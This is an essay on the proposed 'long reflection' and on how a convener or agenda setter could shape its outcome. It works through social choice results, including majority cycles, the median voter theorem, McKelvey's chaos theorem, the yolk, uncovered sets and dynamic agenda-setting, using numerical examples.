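# Agenda-Setting Power over a Long Reflection

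## What a long reflection is and what its convener decides

A long reflection is a proposed period, lasting at least centuries, in which humanity would work out what is of value before making irreversible choices about the far future. Settling other star systems is the usual example of a choice that should wait. The idea comes mainly from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Both helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources.

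### The first statements

MacAskill gave an early account of the long reflection in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He started from past moral errors. Aristotle took ethics very seriously and was ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill thought that people today probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find just as bad, and that a civilisation that spread to the stars now would take those beliefs along. He proposed that humanity first bring the risk of extinction close to zero. Then, with far more intelligence and knowledge than it has today, it would put off settling the stars while it studied what is worth doing there. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts even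 one billion years, that delay would take up one part in 100,000 of the time.

He also had a more political reason. People disagree deeply about what a good future would contain, but people with very different views could all agree to find out first, and could then coordinate on that. Much of the proposal's appeal is that nobody has to give up a view to join. Joining also means trusting a procedure whose details somebody else will fill in.

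A year later, in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) defined a long reflection as a long period, "perhaps tens of thousands of years", in which civilisation dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value. They asked whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that calls for one and, if so, how to implement it. They tagged the topic partly as mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that people with their own aims and information still produce a desired result.

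Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) made the long reflection the second of three phases. According to the passages in *What is existential security?*, a forum post about the book, humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which its long-term potential is safe, then reflect, and then achieve that potential. Ord's version is looser than MacAskill's. In extracts that MichaelA and other readers collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), Ord guessed that the period would last "centuries (or more)" and compared it to the Renaissance, with ordinary life and most kinds of progress carrying on around it. Humanity would not have to finish reflecting, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each bold and possibly irreversible step. That changes the job of whoever runs the process, because someone must repeatedly judge whether confidence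 is high enough, whereas MacAskill's early picture has one long pause with a decision at the end.

Estimates of the reflection's length range from "centuries" to "a million years" in the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection*. MacAskill gave the second figure in a September 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. He said there that he thought events were very unlikely to go this way. He also called how to set up the reflection a "super important" question, and left it open.

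### What someone has to settle beforehand

The convener is whoever sets up the deliberation, which might be one person, a council, a treaty conference or a government. The convener has to settle at least seven matters before the first session, and the early statements give partial guidance on some of them.

The convener's most obvious decision is who takes part. MacAskill's figure of 10 billion participants seems to include everybody. A reader of MichaelA's collection pointed out that some people have no interest in moral philosophy and would do it badly and unhappily. MichaelA replied that not everyone should take part, and guessed that MacAskill might have meant 10 billion suited people out of a larger population, or might have been counting people who contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going. Under either reading, someone must decide who is suited. A reflection lasting thousands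 of years also needs a rule for replacing members, and the people who write that rule will be choosing which views hold a majority in later centuries.

The convener next sets the remit, which is the question the participants must answer and the limits on what they may propose. "What is of value?" is too broad to put to a vote, so a convener would have to split it into narrower questions, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people, whether animals count equally, and whether one plan should govern all settled space. In doing so, the convener might leave out related questions. Third, the convener chooses the order and wording of the questions. A group that has already agreed that more happy lives make the world better has partly answered the question of whether to settle space. And "May we fill the galaxy?" may not get the same reply as "May we leave the galaxy empty?", though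 the choice is the same. Framing means presenting one question in different words or contexts, which may change how people judge it.

A convener can also influence the reflection through the evidence it supplies. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that AI systems might do moral philosophy during the reflection. They would offer arguments and perhaps create new and informative experiences, while people would judge right and wrong, at least at first. He thought it reckless to tell such systems to find out what is right and then do it. Under his proposal people still make the final judgement, but whoever builds or chooses the systems has considerable influence over it, since participants can only weigh the arguments they hear.

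A long reflection also requires some limits on what people do while it lasts. The same reader who asked about membership worried that only a totalitarian world government could stop people from acting on their own for 10,000 years. MichaelA answered that the reflection need only prevent actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes, so people could still do minor things and things they are already very confident are good. This makes the ban much narrower, but someone has to decide which actions it covers.

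Participants may well still disagree when the discussion ends. In an interview in the same collection, Ord's standard is a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power today. MacAskill said that some disputes might never end, and that a compromise could then let different parts of civilisation follow different values. He also floated a plan to divide the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, and let the owners trade, though he doubted that it was the best process. These three ways of settling a dispute could produce three different futures from the same set of opinions.

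Finally, someone has to decide when the reflection stops, because it has no natural end. A convener with that power can wait until the view they favour is ahead.

MacAskill's general advice, in a passage that MichaelA reproduces, was to lock in as little as possible. He recommended committing to no particular moral method and promoting only what looks good on nearly any view, such as knowledge, empathy, cooperation and time. This is sensible advice about resources, but it helps less with procedure. Even if a long reflection commits to no moral theory, it needs a first question and a rule for what happens if nobody agrees.

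### Design, proposal and persuasion

The power to shape a conclusion comes in three forms, and the remedies for them differ.

A convener designs the process once, before anyone deliberates, but the effects can last. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, point to path dependence, the tendency of past decisions and institutions to constrain later ones. They add that path dependence affects which institutions people come to have as well as what those institutions decide. A founding rule that looks like a detail could therefore still shape the discussion many generations later.

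An agenda is the set of options put to a group, along with the order and grouping in which the group decides among them. An agenda setter chooses what goes to the group next. A convener may fix the whole agenda at the start or leave it to a chair, a committee or members taking turns. Unlike a convener with a fixed list, a chair who picks each proposal after seeing the last result can react to how people vote.

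Persuasion works by changing participants' judgements. The convener can persuade through the choice of wording and evidence, and someone with no official role can do so with a good speech. Design and proposal can change the outcome even when nobody changes their mind.

One common remedy for concentrated power is to fill an office by lot or rotate it. This suits the agenda setter, whose job recurs and can change hands, but it fits the convener poorly, because whoever sets up the lottery, decides who can enter it and defines the winner's powers is already a convener.

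### One cycle among three people

Voting theory shows how procedure can change an outcome even when nobody's opinion changes. It is useful for studying a long reflection, although the goal is consensus, because the convener's rules matter most where participants still disagree.

Suppose three delegates must choose among three futures. Under A, humanity settles other stars under a single shared plan. Under B, it divides the reachable galaxies among many groups, each free to follow its own values. Under C, it stays in the solar system. Ruth wants as much good as possible on the largest scale and thinks a shared plan would achieve the most, so she ranks the futures A, B, C. Tomas fears above all that one plan will bind everyone, so he ranks them B, C, A. Ines would prefer to stay, but she dreads an uncoordinated scramble more than a planned expansion, so she ranks them C, A, B.

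In pairwise comparisons, Ruth and Ines prefer A to B, Ruth and Tomas prefer B to C, and Tomas and Ines prefer C to A. The majority relation is the list of which option more voters prefer in each pair. Here it runs in a circle, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each delegate does. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the French mathematician Condorcet described it in 1785.

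Suppose the delegates vote twice, first between two of the options and then between the winner and the third. Suppose also that they vote sincerely, meaning that everyone votes for the option they like better at each step, without looking ahead. The option introduced last then always wins. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

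The same is true of any cycle of three options, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. Call the option voted on last Z, the option it beats X, and the option it loses to Y. Because the three form a cycle, X must beat Y. The first vote therefore removes Y, the only option that beats Z, and Z then beats X. So a convener who knows the three rankings can get any of the three futures by putting it last.

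The delegates might see this coming. Sophisticated voting means voting at each step according to the final outcome that each choice will lead to. Take the agenda with C last. If A survives the first vote it will lose to C, and if B survives it will beat C. The first vote is on its face a choice between A and B, but its real stakes are C against B. Ruth prefers B to C, so she votes for B over her own favourite, A. Tomas joins her and B wins both votes. Working backwards in the same way for the other two agendas gives this result:

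| First vote | Introduced last | Winner with sincere voting | Winner with sophisticated voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

Even if the delegates look ahead, a convener can still secure any of the futures by choosing the right voting order, but the order needed is different. This creates a risk for a convener who misjudges how the delegates will vote. Suppose a convener shares Ines's ranking, expects sincere voting and puts C last in the voting order. If the delegates look ahead, the result is B, the outcome that convener likes least. A convener also cannot simply require honest voting. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that people can manipulate basically any voting system, at least in some circumstances, by misstating what they want.

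These results depend on the cycle. Suppose that Ines changes her mind about the scramble and now ranks C first, then B, then A. B then beats A with the votes of Tomas and Ines, and still beats C with the votes of Ruth and Tomas. This makes B a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. With sincere voting, B now wins under all three agendas because it wins every contest it enters, and sophisticated voting gives the same result. The convener can no longer change the outcome by reordering the votes, but can still do so by leaving B off the list, in which case C wins by two votes to one.

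The default, which stands if the current proposal fails, matters just as much. In the original cycle, every two-way contest splits two to one. If replacing the default takes more than a simple majority, which among three delegates means unanimity, then C always survives as the default, as A or B would in its place. Under this stricter rule, the convener can no longer control the result by choosing the order of votes, and whoever chose the default determines it instead.

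In the extracts that MichaelA gives, Ord suggests delaying options that would close off many others, or requiring a large supermajority for them. He has a good reason, since a group can leave a reversible state later but cannot undo an extinction. But the rule favors some delegates over others. If a determined minority can keep humanity at home by objecting to leaving, Ines gets her first choice for as long as she holds out.

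One can test how much of the conclusion could be due to the convener by keeping the participants and their opinions fixed, changing one of the convener's decisions, and seeing whether the result changes. Wording and evidence affect the opinions themselves, so for those decisions only the participants are kept fixed. In the three-way cycle, changing the voting order can make any of the options win, and the chaos theorem shows that the order can have a much wider effect when there are many options. Drawing the order by lot would give each future a one-in-three chance, so the result would be decided by chance rather than by the convener or the delegates' judgement.

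The answer also affects what people could learn from a long reflection. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would make him doubt that there is. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still listed as an open question whether humanity would converge on the correct theory given enough time. Agreement can count as evidence of moral truth only to the extent that the same people would have reached it under a different convener.

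## The chaos theorem and the limits of an agenda fixed in advance

Ruth, Tomas and Ines chose among three futures with nothing in between, but many questions in a long reflection would be matters of degree, such as how much of the reachable universe to settle or how much freedom each settlement should have. Political scientists study such choices with the spatial model, in which each possible decision is a point on a line, on a plane or in a space of more dimensions. Each voter has an ideal point, the decision they would like best, and in the simplest version they prefer whichever of two options is nearer to it. The best-known results on agenda power and the clearest limits on that power both come from this model.

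### One dimension

Suppose five delegates have to decide only what share of the reachable galaxies to settle, and their ideal shares are 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent. The middle delegate and the two who want less would vote for 30 per cent over any higher figure, and the middle delegate and the two who want more would vote for it over any lower one. So 30 per cent is a Condorcet winner.

The economist Duncan Black proved the general result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. Miller (2014) sets out its conditions in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. The options must lie on one line, the number of voters must be odd, and preferences must be single-peaked, meaning that a voter comparing two options on the same side of their ideal point prefers the nearer one. The median voter's ideal point then beats every other option under simple majority rule. Voters need not treat the two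 sides of their ideal point alike, so the theorem still holds if some of them would much rather settle too little than too much. With an even number of voters, there is usually a small range of unbeaten options between the two middle ideal points, and no Condorcet winner.

As with Ines's changed ranking, the convener cannot defeat this winner by reordering the votes, but can leave it off the list. If each delegate cares only about how far an option is from their own ideal, the listed option nearest the median delegate's ideal wins. A convener who wants a lot of settlement could offer only 0, 55 and 100 per cent, and 55 would win.

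### Plott's condition

If the delegates must also decide how much freedom each settlement should have, each delegate's ideal is a point on a plane, and a Condorcet winner almost never exists.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott identified the conditions under which no majority would vote to replace a winning option. Suppose there is an odd number of voters, each with a different ideal point and a preference for options nearer to it. One voter's ideal point must lie exactly at the winning option, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie on a straight line through that option, on opposite sides of it. Any other proposal is then closer to at most one member of each pair and farther from the voter in the middle, so it cannot get a majority.

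A small change can upset this balance. Suppose one voter is at the centre of a compass and four others are one unit to the north, south, east and west. The centre is a Condorcet winner. If the eastern voter moves a tenth of a unit north, the northern, eastern and western voters all prefer a point a tiny step north and very slightly west of the centre, and the centre loses to that point by three votes to two.

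A very large electorate does not by itself remove the problem. In *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) extended Plott's condition to a continuous spread of voters. They proved that a point is stable only if, for every cone of directions leading away from it, as many voters want to move into that cone as into the opposite one. For MacAskill's 10 billion participants to reach a stable outcome, their preferences would have to balance in this way in every direction around it.

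### From one point to almost any other

The political scientist McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when every option can be beaten by another, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space of options to any other. This is the core of what people now call the chaos theorem.

In a small example, voter A's preferred outcome is (0, 0), voter B's is (10, 0) and voter C's is (5, 9). The letters now stand for people rather than futures. The first number could measure how much to settle and the second how much freedom to give settlers. The scales are arbitrary, so a negative number means less than A wants. The default is (5, 3), near the middle of the triangle formed by the three points. The setter makes three proposals in turn, and each voter chooses between the proposal and the current option,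 picking whichever is nearer to their preferred outcome.

| Option | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 | (default) |
| (5, −2.9) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 11.90 | A and B |
| (15, 2.7) | 15.24 | 5.68 | 11.82 | B and C |
| (−5.5, 14) | 15.04 | 20.89 | 11.63 | A and C |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three voters end up much farther from their ideals than they were at the start. At each vote, the two supporters gain at most a fifth of a unit, while the third voter loses between 6 and 15 units. Each voter is the loser once. If someone now proposed (5, 3) again, it would pass unanimously, so these four options form a majority cycle.

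To find each proposal, the setter draws the line through two voters' ideal points and reflects the current option across it. Every point on the line is equally far from the current option and its mirror image, so both voters are indifferent between the two. Moving the proposal slightly back towards the line makes both voters prefer it to the current option. The line through A and B is the horizontal axis, so the mirror image of (5, 3) is (5, −3), and the setter proposes (5, −2.9). Reflecting (5, −2.9) across the line through B and C gives about (15.10, 2.71), so the setter next proposes (15, 2.7). Reflecting that point across the line through A and C gives about (−5.63, 14.16), and the final proposal falls just short of this.

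No sensible setter would want a result that everybody dislikes, but a setter can use the same method to get the result they prefer. Suppose the setter shares C's ideal, (5, 9). It would lose a direct vote against the default, (5, 3), because A and B are both nearer to the default. But the setter can reach it in two votes by first proposing (10, 5.8), which B and C prefer to the default, and then (5, 9), which A and C prefer to (10, 5.8).

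The general argument has two stages. First, unless some option is unbeaten, the setter can always find a proposal that beats the current option and lies farther from the voters, and can repeat this to move the outcome as far away as they like. Second, any given target will beat an option that is far enough away, so the setter finishes by proposing the target. The setter must be free to add whatever intermediate proposals are needed, a condition that *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) includes in its statement of the theorem. A chair who can only reorder a list written by others has much less power.

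The result also holds when voters' preferences are not based on distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that each voter's preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have the same preferences in any neighbourhood. Under these conditions, a sequence of majority votes can still lead from almost any point to almost any other, including to outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative.

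In 1978 the political scientist Norman Schofield proved a theorem that readers often confuse with McKelvey's. In Schofield's theorem, as Miller explains, the outcome moves continuously, without jumps. On a plane, this keeps it essentially within the Pareto set, the options from which no change can help one voter without hurting another. In the example, the Pareto set is the triangle, and the setter left it only by jumping across its sides.

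This protection disappears when there are more questions. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) gives the number of dimensions needed when preferences are smooth. With an odd number of voters, there is almost never an unbeaten option in two or more dimensions, and a majority path joins any two points in four or more. Both thresholds are one dimension higher with an even number of voters. A long reflection would surely have more than five open questions, so a rule of moving in small steps could not by itself keep it within the Pareto set.

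The setter's position is different when an unbeaten point exists. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, studied even-sized groups of at least four voters with exactly one unbeaten point, which is neither on the edge of the policy space nor at any voter's ideal point. Such a point may not beat every other option directly, but they proved, again using reflections, that a finite series of majority votes leads to it from any starting point. Once the group reaches it, no proposal can move the group away.

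### The yolk, and why moving outward is slow

The theorems alarmed political scientists. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle complained that the theorems had caused "much mischief". Part of the trouble is that the chaos theorem establishes that a route exists for the setter but does not give its length.

The yolk measures how far the voters are from Plott's balance. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. When the number of voters is odd, an option is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. The median lines usually have no common point, but they often pass close to one another. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. Its centre marks the middle of the electorate, and its radius, r, is larger the further the voters are from balance and zero if the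 balance is perfect.

For three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle. In the example, its centre is about (5, 2.94) and its radius is about 2.94, so the default of (5, 3) was almost exactly at the yolk's centre.

To see how far one vote can move the outcome, take an option at distance d from the centre. Along any line through it, the options that beat it lie between it and its mirror image in the median line perpendicular to that line. Every median line meets the yolk, so this one is at most d + r from the option, when it touches the far side of the yolk. The mirror image is then 2(d + r) from the option, or d + 2r from the centre on the opposite side. A single vote can therefore increase the distance from the centre by at most 2r. Any option also beats every option more than 2r farther from the centre, so the setter has to overshoot a target by that much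 to be sure of winning the last vote.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses this geometry to show that a setter can move the group toward the centre more easily than away from it. One vote can bring the group to the centre from any default more than 2r away, and two votes can take it from any default to any point nearer the centre. Moving outward, k votes can add at most 2kr to the distance from the centre. In the example, each vote could add at most 5.88. Three votes increased the outcome's distance from the centre from 0.06 to 5.84, then 10.00, then 15.25, and a single vote would bring it back.

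Voters may also well notice what the setter is doing, because gaining nearly 2r at each step means swinging the outcome from one side of the space to the other, further each time. Feld and colleagues considered a rule that no proposal may lie more than 6r from the current option. When the current option is 2r from the centre, the setter can still move the outcome the full 2r outward in one vote. At 10r the setter can gain at most about 0.6r, and at 30r about 0.2r. Feld and colleagues thought such a rule would probably stop outward movement at some distance on a plane, but would not do so in higher dimensions.

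How much this constrains a convener depends on the size of the yolk relative to the spread of opinion. Miller reports that when simulated ideal points are drawn at random from an even or bell-shaped distribution, the yolk shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of voters. With several hundred voters, its radius is about a quarter of that in most small groups. If this pattern held for billions of participants, the yolk would be tiny, and a setter would need an extremely long agenda to reach an outcome far from the centre.

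But opinion may be clustered, as in Miller's example of 435 voters in two tight groups, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, much like the modern US House of Representatives. The yolk is far larger here and lies against the inner edge of the majority group. If one voter moved from left to right, the yolk would flip to the other side. In an assembly this divided, choosing one member could give a convener more influence over the result than choosing the order of votes.

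The setter has even more freedom when voters form three camps. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) point out that any number of voters can behave almost exactly like three if they form three groups near the corners of an equilateral triangle. Ten billion people divided in this way over the future of the galaxy would give a setter about as much freedom as A, B and C do. A large number of participants is therefore no safeguard unless their views are also spread out.

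### Voters who look ahead

So far the voters have been voting sincerely. They have little choice if they learn of each proposal only when it comes up. If the setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance, the voters can work backwards from the last vote, which gives them some protection.

The limit depends on a relation called covering. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper published in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast examined what majority rule produces when everyone acts strategically. According to Feld, Grofman and Miller, the published version established that, with sophisticated voting on an agenda fixed in advance, the setter can never obtain an outcome that the default covers.

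The reason is easiest to see with two votes. Suppose the setter puts a target against the default, and then the winner against some third option. For the target to win overall, it must beat the third option. If the default covers the target, the default also beats that third option. The voters can then see that the first vote decides between the default and the target as final outcomes, and a majority prefers the default.

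If the default does not cover the target, the setter can use the third option as a threat. Suppose the setter wants C's ideal, (5, 9), and the default is (5, 3). The first vote is between these two, and the winner then faces (10, 5.8). Voter A is much nearer to (5, 3) than to (5, 9), but (5, 3) would lose to (10, 5.8), which A likes even less than (5, 9). So A votes with C for (5, 9), which then wins the second vote as well. The setter gets this outcome even though the voters look ahead correctly. The same thing happened with the three futures in the earlier cycle, none of which covers another.

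An agenda of this kind can even produce (15, 2.7), with (5, −2.9) as the threat. All three voters would prefer (10, 0) to (15, 2.7), but the setter leaves (10, 0) off the list. The setter cannot get (−5.5, 14), because all three voters prefer the default to it and the default therefore covers it.

Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the default last, which limits the setter more strictly. As Feld and colleagues note, the outcome must then be either the default or something that beats it directly, whether or not the voters look ahead. The setter can do no better than make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of one such option. For the setter who shares C's ideal, the best option is close to (7.2, 5.1), which B and C support and which is 4.5 units from C's ideal, compared with 6 for the default. The table gives the results for a default of (5, 3).

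| Rules | (7.2, 5.1) | (5, 9) | (15, 2.7) | (−5.5, 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals revealed one at a time, sincere voting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agenda announced in advance, default comes first, voters look ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agenda announced in advance, default comes last | Yes | No | No | No |

The covering limit can also be expressed in terms of the yolk radius, r. If the default lies at distance d from the centre, the setter can obtain nothing farther out than d + 4r, or d + 2r when the default comes last. A related bound applies to the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers. Miller (2025), in *Covering and the uncovered set*, notes that this set includes every possible winner of strategic voting under the amendment procedure, the kind of pairwise agenda used here. This holds when every available option is on the agenda, but a setter who chooses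 what to leave out is limited only by which options the default covers, which is how (15, 2.7) could win.

McKelvey showed that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. Feld and colleagues tightened this to 3.7r in 1987, and their preliminary calculations gave about 2.83r for three voters. Miller examined many arrangements by computer and found that the boundary generally lies 2r to 2.5r from the centre. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) derived exact conditions for an option to win under the amendment procedure, which can narrow the set further.

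These bounds are loose if the yolk is large. For three voters in an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set is the whole Pareto set, as the 1987 paper shows. The triangle in the example here is nearly equilateral, and that paper's method excludes only a sliver about a hundredth of a unit high at C's corner. Shepsle and Weingast regarded their limit as loose and thought that setters could typically get close to their own ideals. Feld, Grofman and Miller replied that this impression came from examples with three voters, and that with more voters the yolk would usually be smaller and the limit tighter. Both seem right about their own cases, so how tightly the limit would constrain a setter in a long reflection depends on which case the reflection resembles.

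The agenda's influence also depends on its form. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, points out that the earlier results on strategic voting assume amendment agendas, while committees and the US Congress often use other kinds. When all the kinds that parliamentary practice allows are available, agendas have more influence on the result, even when everyone votes strategically. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote is often not bound by the covering limit.

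### Splitting the question

Some assemblies limit the setter in another way, by allowing each vote to change the answer to only one question. The median voter theorem then applies to each question separately. In the example, the median is 5 on the first scale and 0 on the second, so the group settles on (5, 0). Many proposals that change both numbers at once would beat (5, 0), but the rule forbids them.

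Such a rule gives stability, but the outcome then depends on how the issue is divided into questions. Suppose the convener replaces the two scales with two mixtures of them, one running along the line from A to C and the other at right angles to it. Nobody's ideal has moved, but the medians now meet at about (2.4, 4.2). C is 5.4 units from the result instead of 9, and B is 8.7 units away instead of 5. Anyone who has to split "What is of value?" into parts has this power, but it is limited. On a plane, every outcome the convener could reach by turning the scales in this way lies in the uncovered set.

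### Fixed opinions, majority rule and a single setter

All these results assume that each voter's preferences stay fixed from the first vote to the last. That is reasonable for a committee that votes all afternoon, but a poor assumption for a centuries-long discussion meant to change minds. If ideal points move, the yolk moves too, and a sequence of votes that a setter planned in advance may stop working halfway. The theorems therefore apply best once people have stopped persuading one another and begun to vote.

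The setter in McKelvey's theorem must also know everyone's preferences, and the voters must act on very small differences. If A, B and C kept the current option unless a change brought them at least a quarter of a unit closer, all three proposals that led to (−5.5, 14) would fail. Both conditions favour the setter, so a real setter should be more tightly limited than the yolk suggests. But a convener with centuries of records and capable AI systems might know people's views rather well.

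Majority rule matters too, because a higher threshold makes unbeaten options more common. Miller cites Joseph Greenberg's 1979 proof that, with m dimensions, an unbeaten option is certain to exist if a proposal needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. That means more than two-thirds for two questions, more than three-quarters for three and more than 90 per cent for nine. These thresholds are for the worst case, and in Miller's example of 435 voters in two groups, 230 votes, or about 53 per cent, is enough. Ord's large supermajority would therefore do much to prevent a setter from leading the group in circles, though it would also protect the default.

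Finally, the theorems describe one setter with no rivals. McKelvey's *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986) examines three settings without such a monopoly: two candidates competing for a large electorate, members of a small committee cooperating freely, and legislators who look ahead while the agenda emerges from their own proposals. In all three, the outcome falls in the uncovered set, so the choice among these institutions may make little difference. Feld, Grofman and Miller likewise argue that the limits on a lone setter apply with more force when several people share control of the agenda. An assembly that chose its setters by lot or rotation should therefore be at least as hard to lead away from the centre of its members' preferences as one with a permanent chair. Who holds the office matters less if the assembly's yolk is small. But if its members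 form three distant camps, the uncovered set may include nearly everything they disagree about, and the outcome could still depend heavily on whose turn it is.

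## An agenda setter who chooses each proposal as the votes come in

Announcing the agenda in advance partly protects voters who look ahead, because the setter then has to keep to it. But over the centuries of a long reflection, the chair would probably choose each question after seeing how the previous vote went. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a setter of this kind and found that most of the protection disappears.

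In the model, one setter makes all the proposals and an odd number of voters decide by majority. The process starts with a default and runs for a fixed, known number of rounds. In each round, the voters choose between the setter's proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The group adopts the winner of the last round. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences and looks ahead, and nobody can make binding promises.

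A setter who chooses each proposal as the votes come in can adapt to each result, but loses the power to make threats. In the earlier example with an announced agenda, the setter got (5, 9) by scheduling a later vote on (10, 5.8), which voter A feared. Without a fixed schedule, A can question whether the setter would make that proposal when the time came.

### Four policies and three rounds

The main example in the paper has four policies, w, x, y and z. Without z, the three voters have the same rankings as Ruth, Tomas and Ines in the earlier cycle, so w, x and y can stand for the same three futures: a single shared plan, independent groups, and staying in the solar system for good. The new option, z, leaves the matter open for a later generation.

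| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Ruth | z | w | x | y |
| Tomas | x | y | z | w |
| Ines | y | z | w | x |

The default is z. The setter wants w, but all three delegates prefer z to w. The only policy that beats z is y, the only one that beats y is x, and w beats x.

If z is still the default in the last round, the setter proposes y, the only alternative that would pass. If the default is y, the setter gets x, and if the default is x, the setter gets w.

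Suppose that two rounds remain and the default is z. If the delegates reject the next proposal, they will end up with y. The setter proposes y. If it passes, the setter will turn y into x in the last round, so the delegates are really choosing between x and y. Ruth and Tomas prefer x, so the proposal passes. By the same reasoning, a default of y with two rounds left leads to w.

With three rounds left, the setter again proposes y. If the delegates accept, they will end up with w, and if they refuse, with x. Ruth and Ines prefer w to x, so they vote for y. They also form the majority for x and then for w in the next two rounds.

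| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

So the group adopts a policy that every delegate likes less than the one it started with, even though no delegate has made a mistake. Ruth votes against z, her favourite, because Tomas and Ines would abandon it for y in the last round. The setter could also propose w immediately, and it would pass, because the delegates know that rejecting it would lead to x.

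With an announced agenda, the setter could get only x, by putting x to the vote first and y second. If the delegates rejected x, y would then beat z, so Ruth and Tomas would vote for x. No announced agenda can produce w, because z covers it.

The delegates would all do better if they could agree to reject every proposal. But Tomas and Ines would both gain by breaking that agreement in the last round, and nobody in the model can enforce it. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs could weaken the setter. An assembly with lasting parties, or with members who care about keeping their word, might resist the setter better than these three.

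### When the setter can always win

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. The example meets this condition because the setter and a majority prefer y to z, x to y and w to x.

The main theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two of them. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies, the setter gets their favourite from every possible default if and only if the problem is manipulable. When the policies form a continuous range, a setter with enough rounds can get as close to their ideal as they like, provided indifferent voters always break the same tie in the same way.

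The proof generalises the table above by starting from the default and repeatedly replacing the current policy with the one the setter likes best among those that beat it. One replacement gives the outcome of a one-round game, two give the outcome of a two-round game, and so on. Each replacement moves the outcome up the setter's ranking, and in a manipulable problem the process can end only at the setter's favourite policy. A setter facing sincere voters could make the same proposals and get the same result. The procedure also matters less than it does with an announced agenda, because the outcome is the same whether the setter can attach a debate-ending clause to any proposal or to none.

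The chaos theorem requires a chain of majority votes from any point to any other. Manipulability requires only that one more improvement is always available, but both a majority and the setter must prefer it. In the original cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A setter who ranks them A, B, C can get A from any default within two rounds, but one who ranks them A, C, B and starts from C is stuck, because only B beats C and the setter likes B less.

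This second setter could have had A by announcing a vote on A followed by one on B, because Ruth and Ines would have accepted A to avoid B. When the setter instead chooses each proposal as the votes come in, Ruth and Ines know that B will never be put to a vote against C, so the threat is empty. Ali and colleagues give a four-policy example that depends on the same kind of empty threat. A convener who doubts a chair's neutrality might therefore insist that the chair choose proposals late in some cases and announce them early in others, but would need to know the chair's preferences to tell which case applied.

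Manipulability may easily fail when the list of policies is short. If the majority relation contains no cycles, manipulability holds only when the Condorcet winner is the setter's favourite.

### Why it pays to combine questions

The five delegates are again deciding what share of the galaxies to settle, and the setter wants 100 per cent. If the default is 30, the median delegate's ideal, the setter cannot change it. If the default is 0, the setter can get just under 60, which the median delegate slightly prefers to 0, but extra rounds bring nothing more. On a single question, the setter cannot improve on any default between the median delegate's ideal and the setter's own.

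With two questions, manipulability still fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose. Ali and colleagues prove that with three or more questions, it almost always holds if people judge options by distance from their own ideals. It holds whenever no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane when plotted on any three of the questions.

The reason is related to Plott's condition. A tiny step from the current policy, within the plane at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal, leaves the setter almost no worse off. The voters' preferences within this plane are almost never perfectly balanced, so a majority will favour a small step in some direction. The setter proposes that step, tilted very slightly towards their own ideal, so that both the majority and the setter gain.

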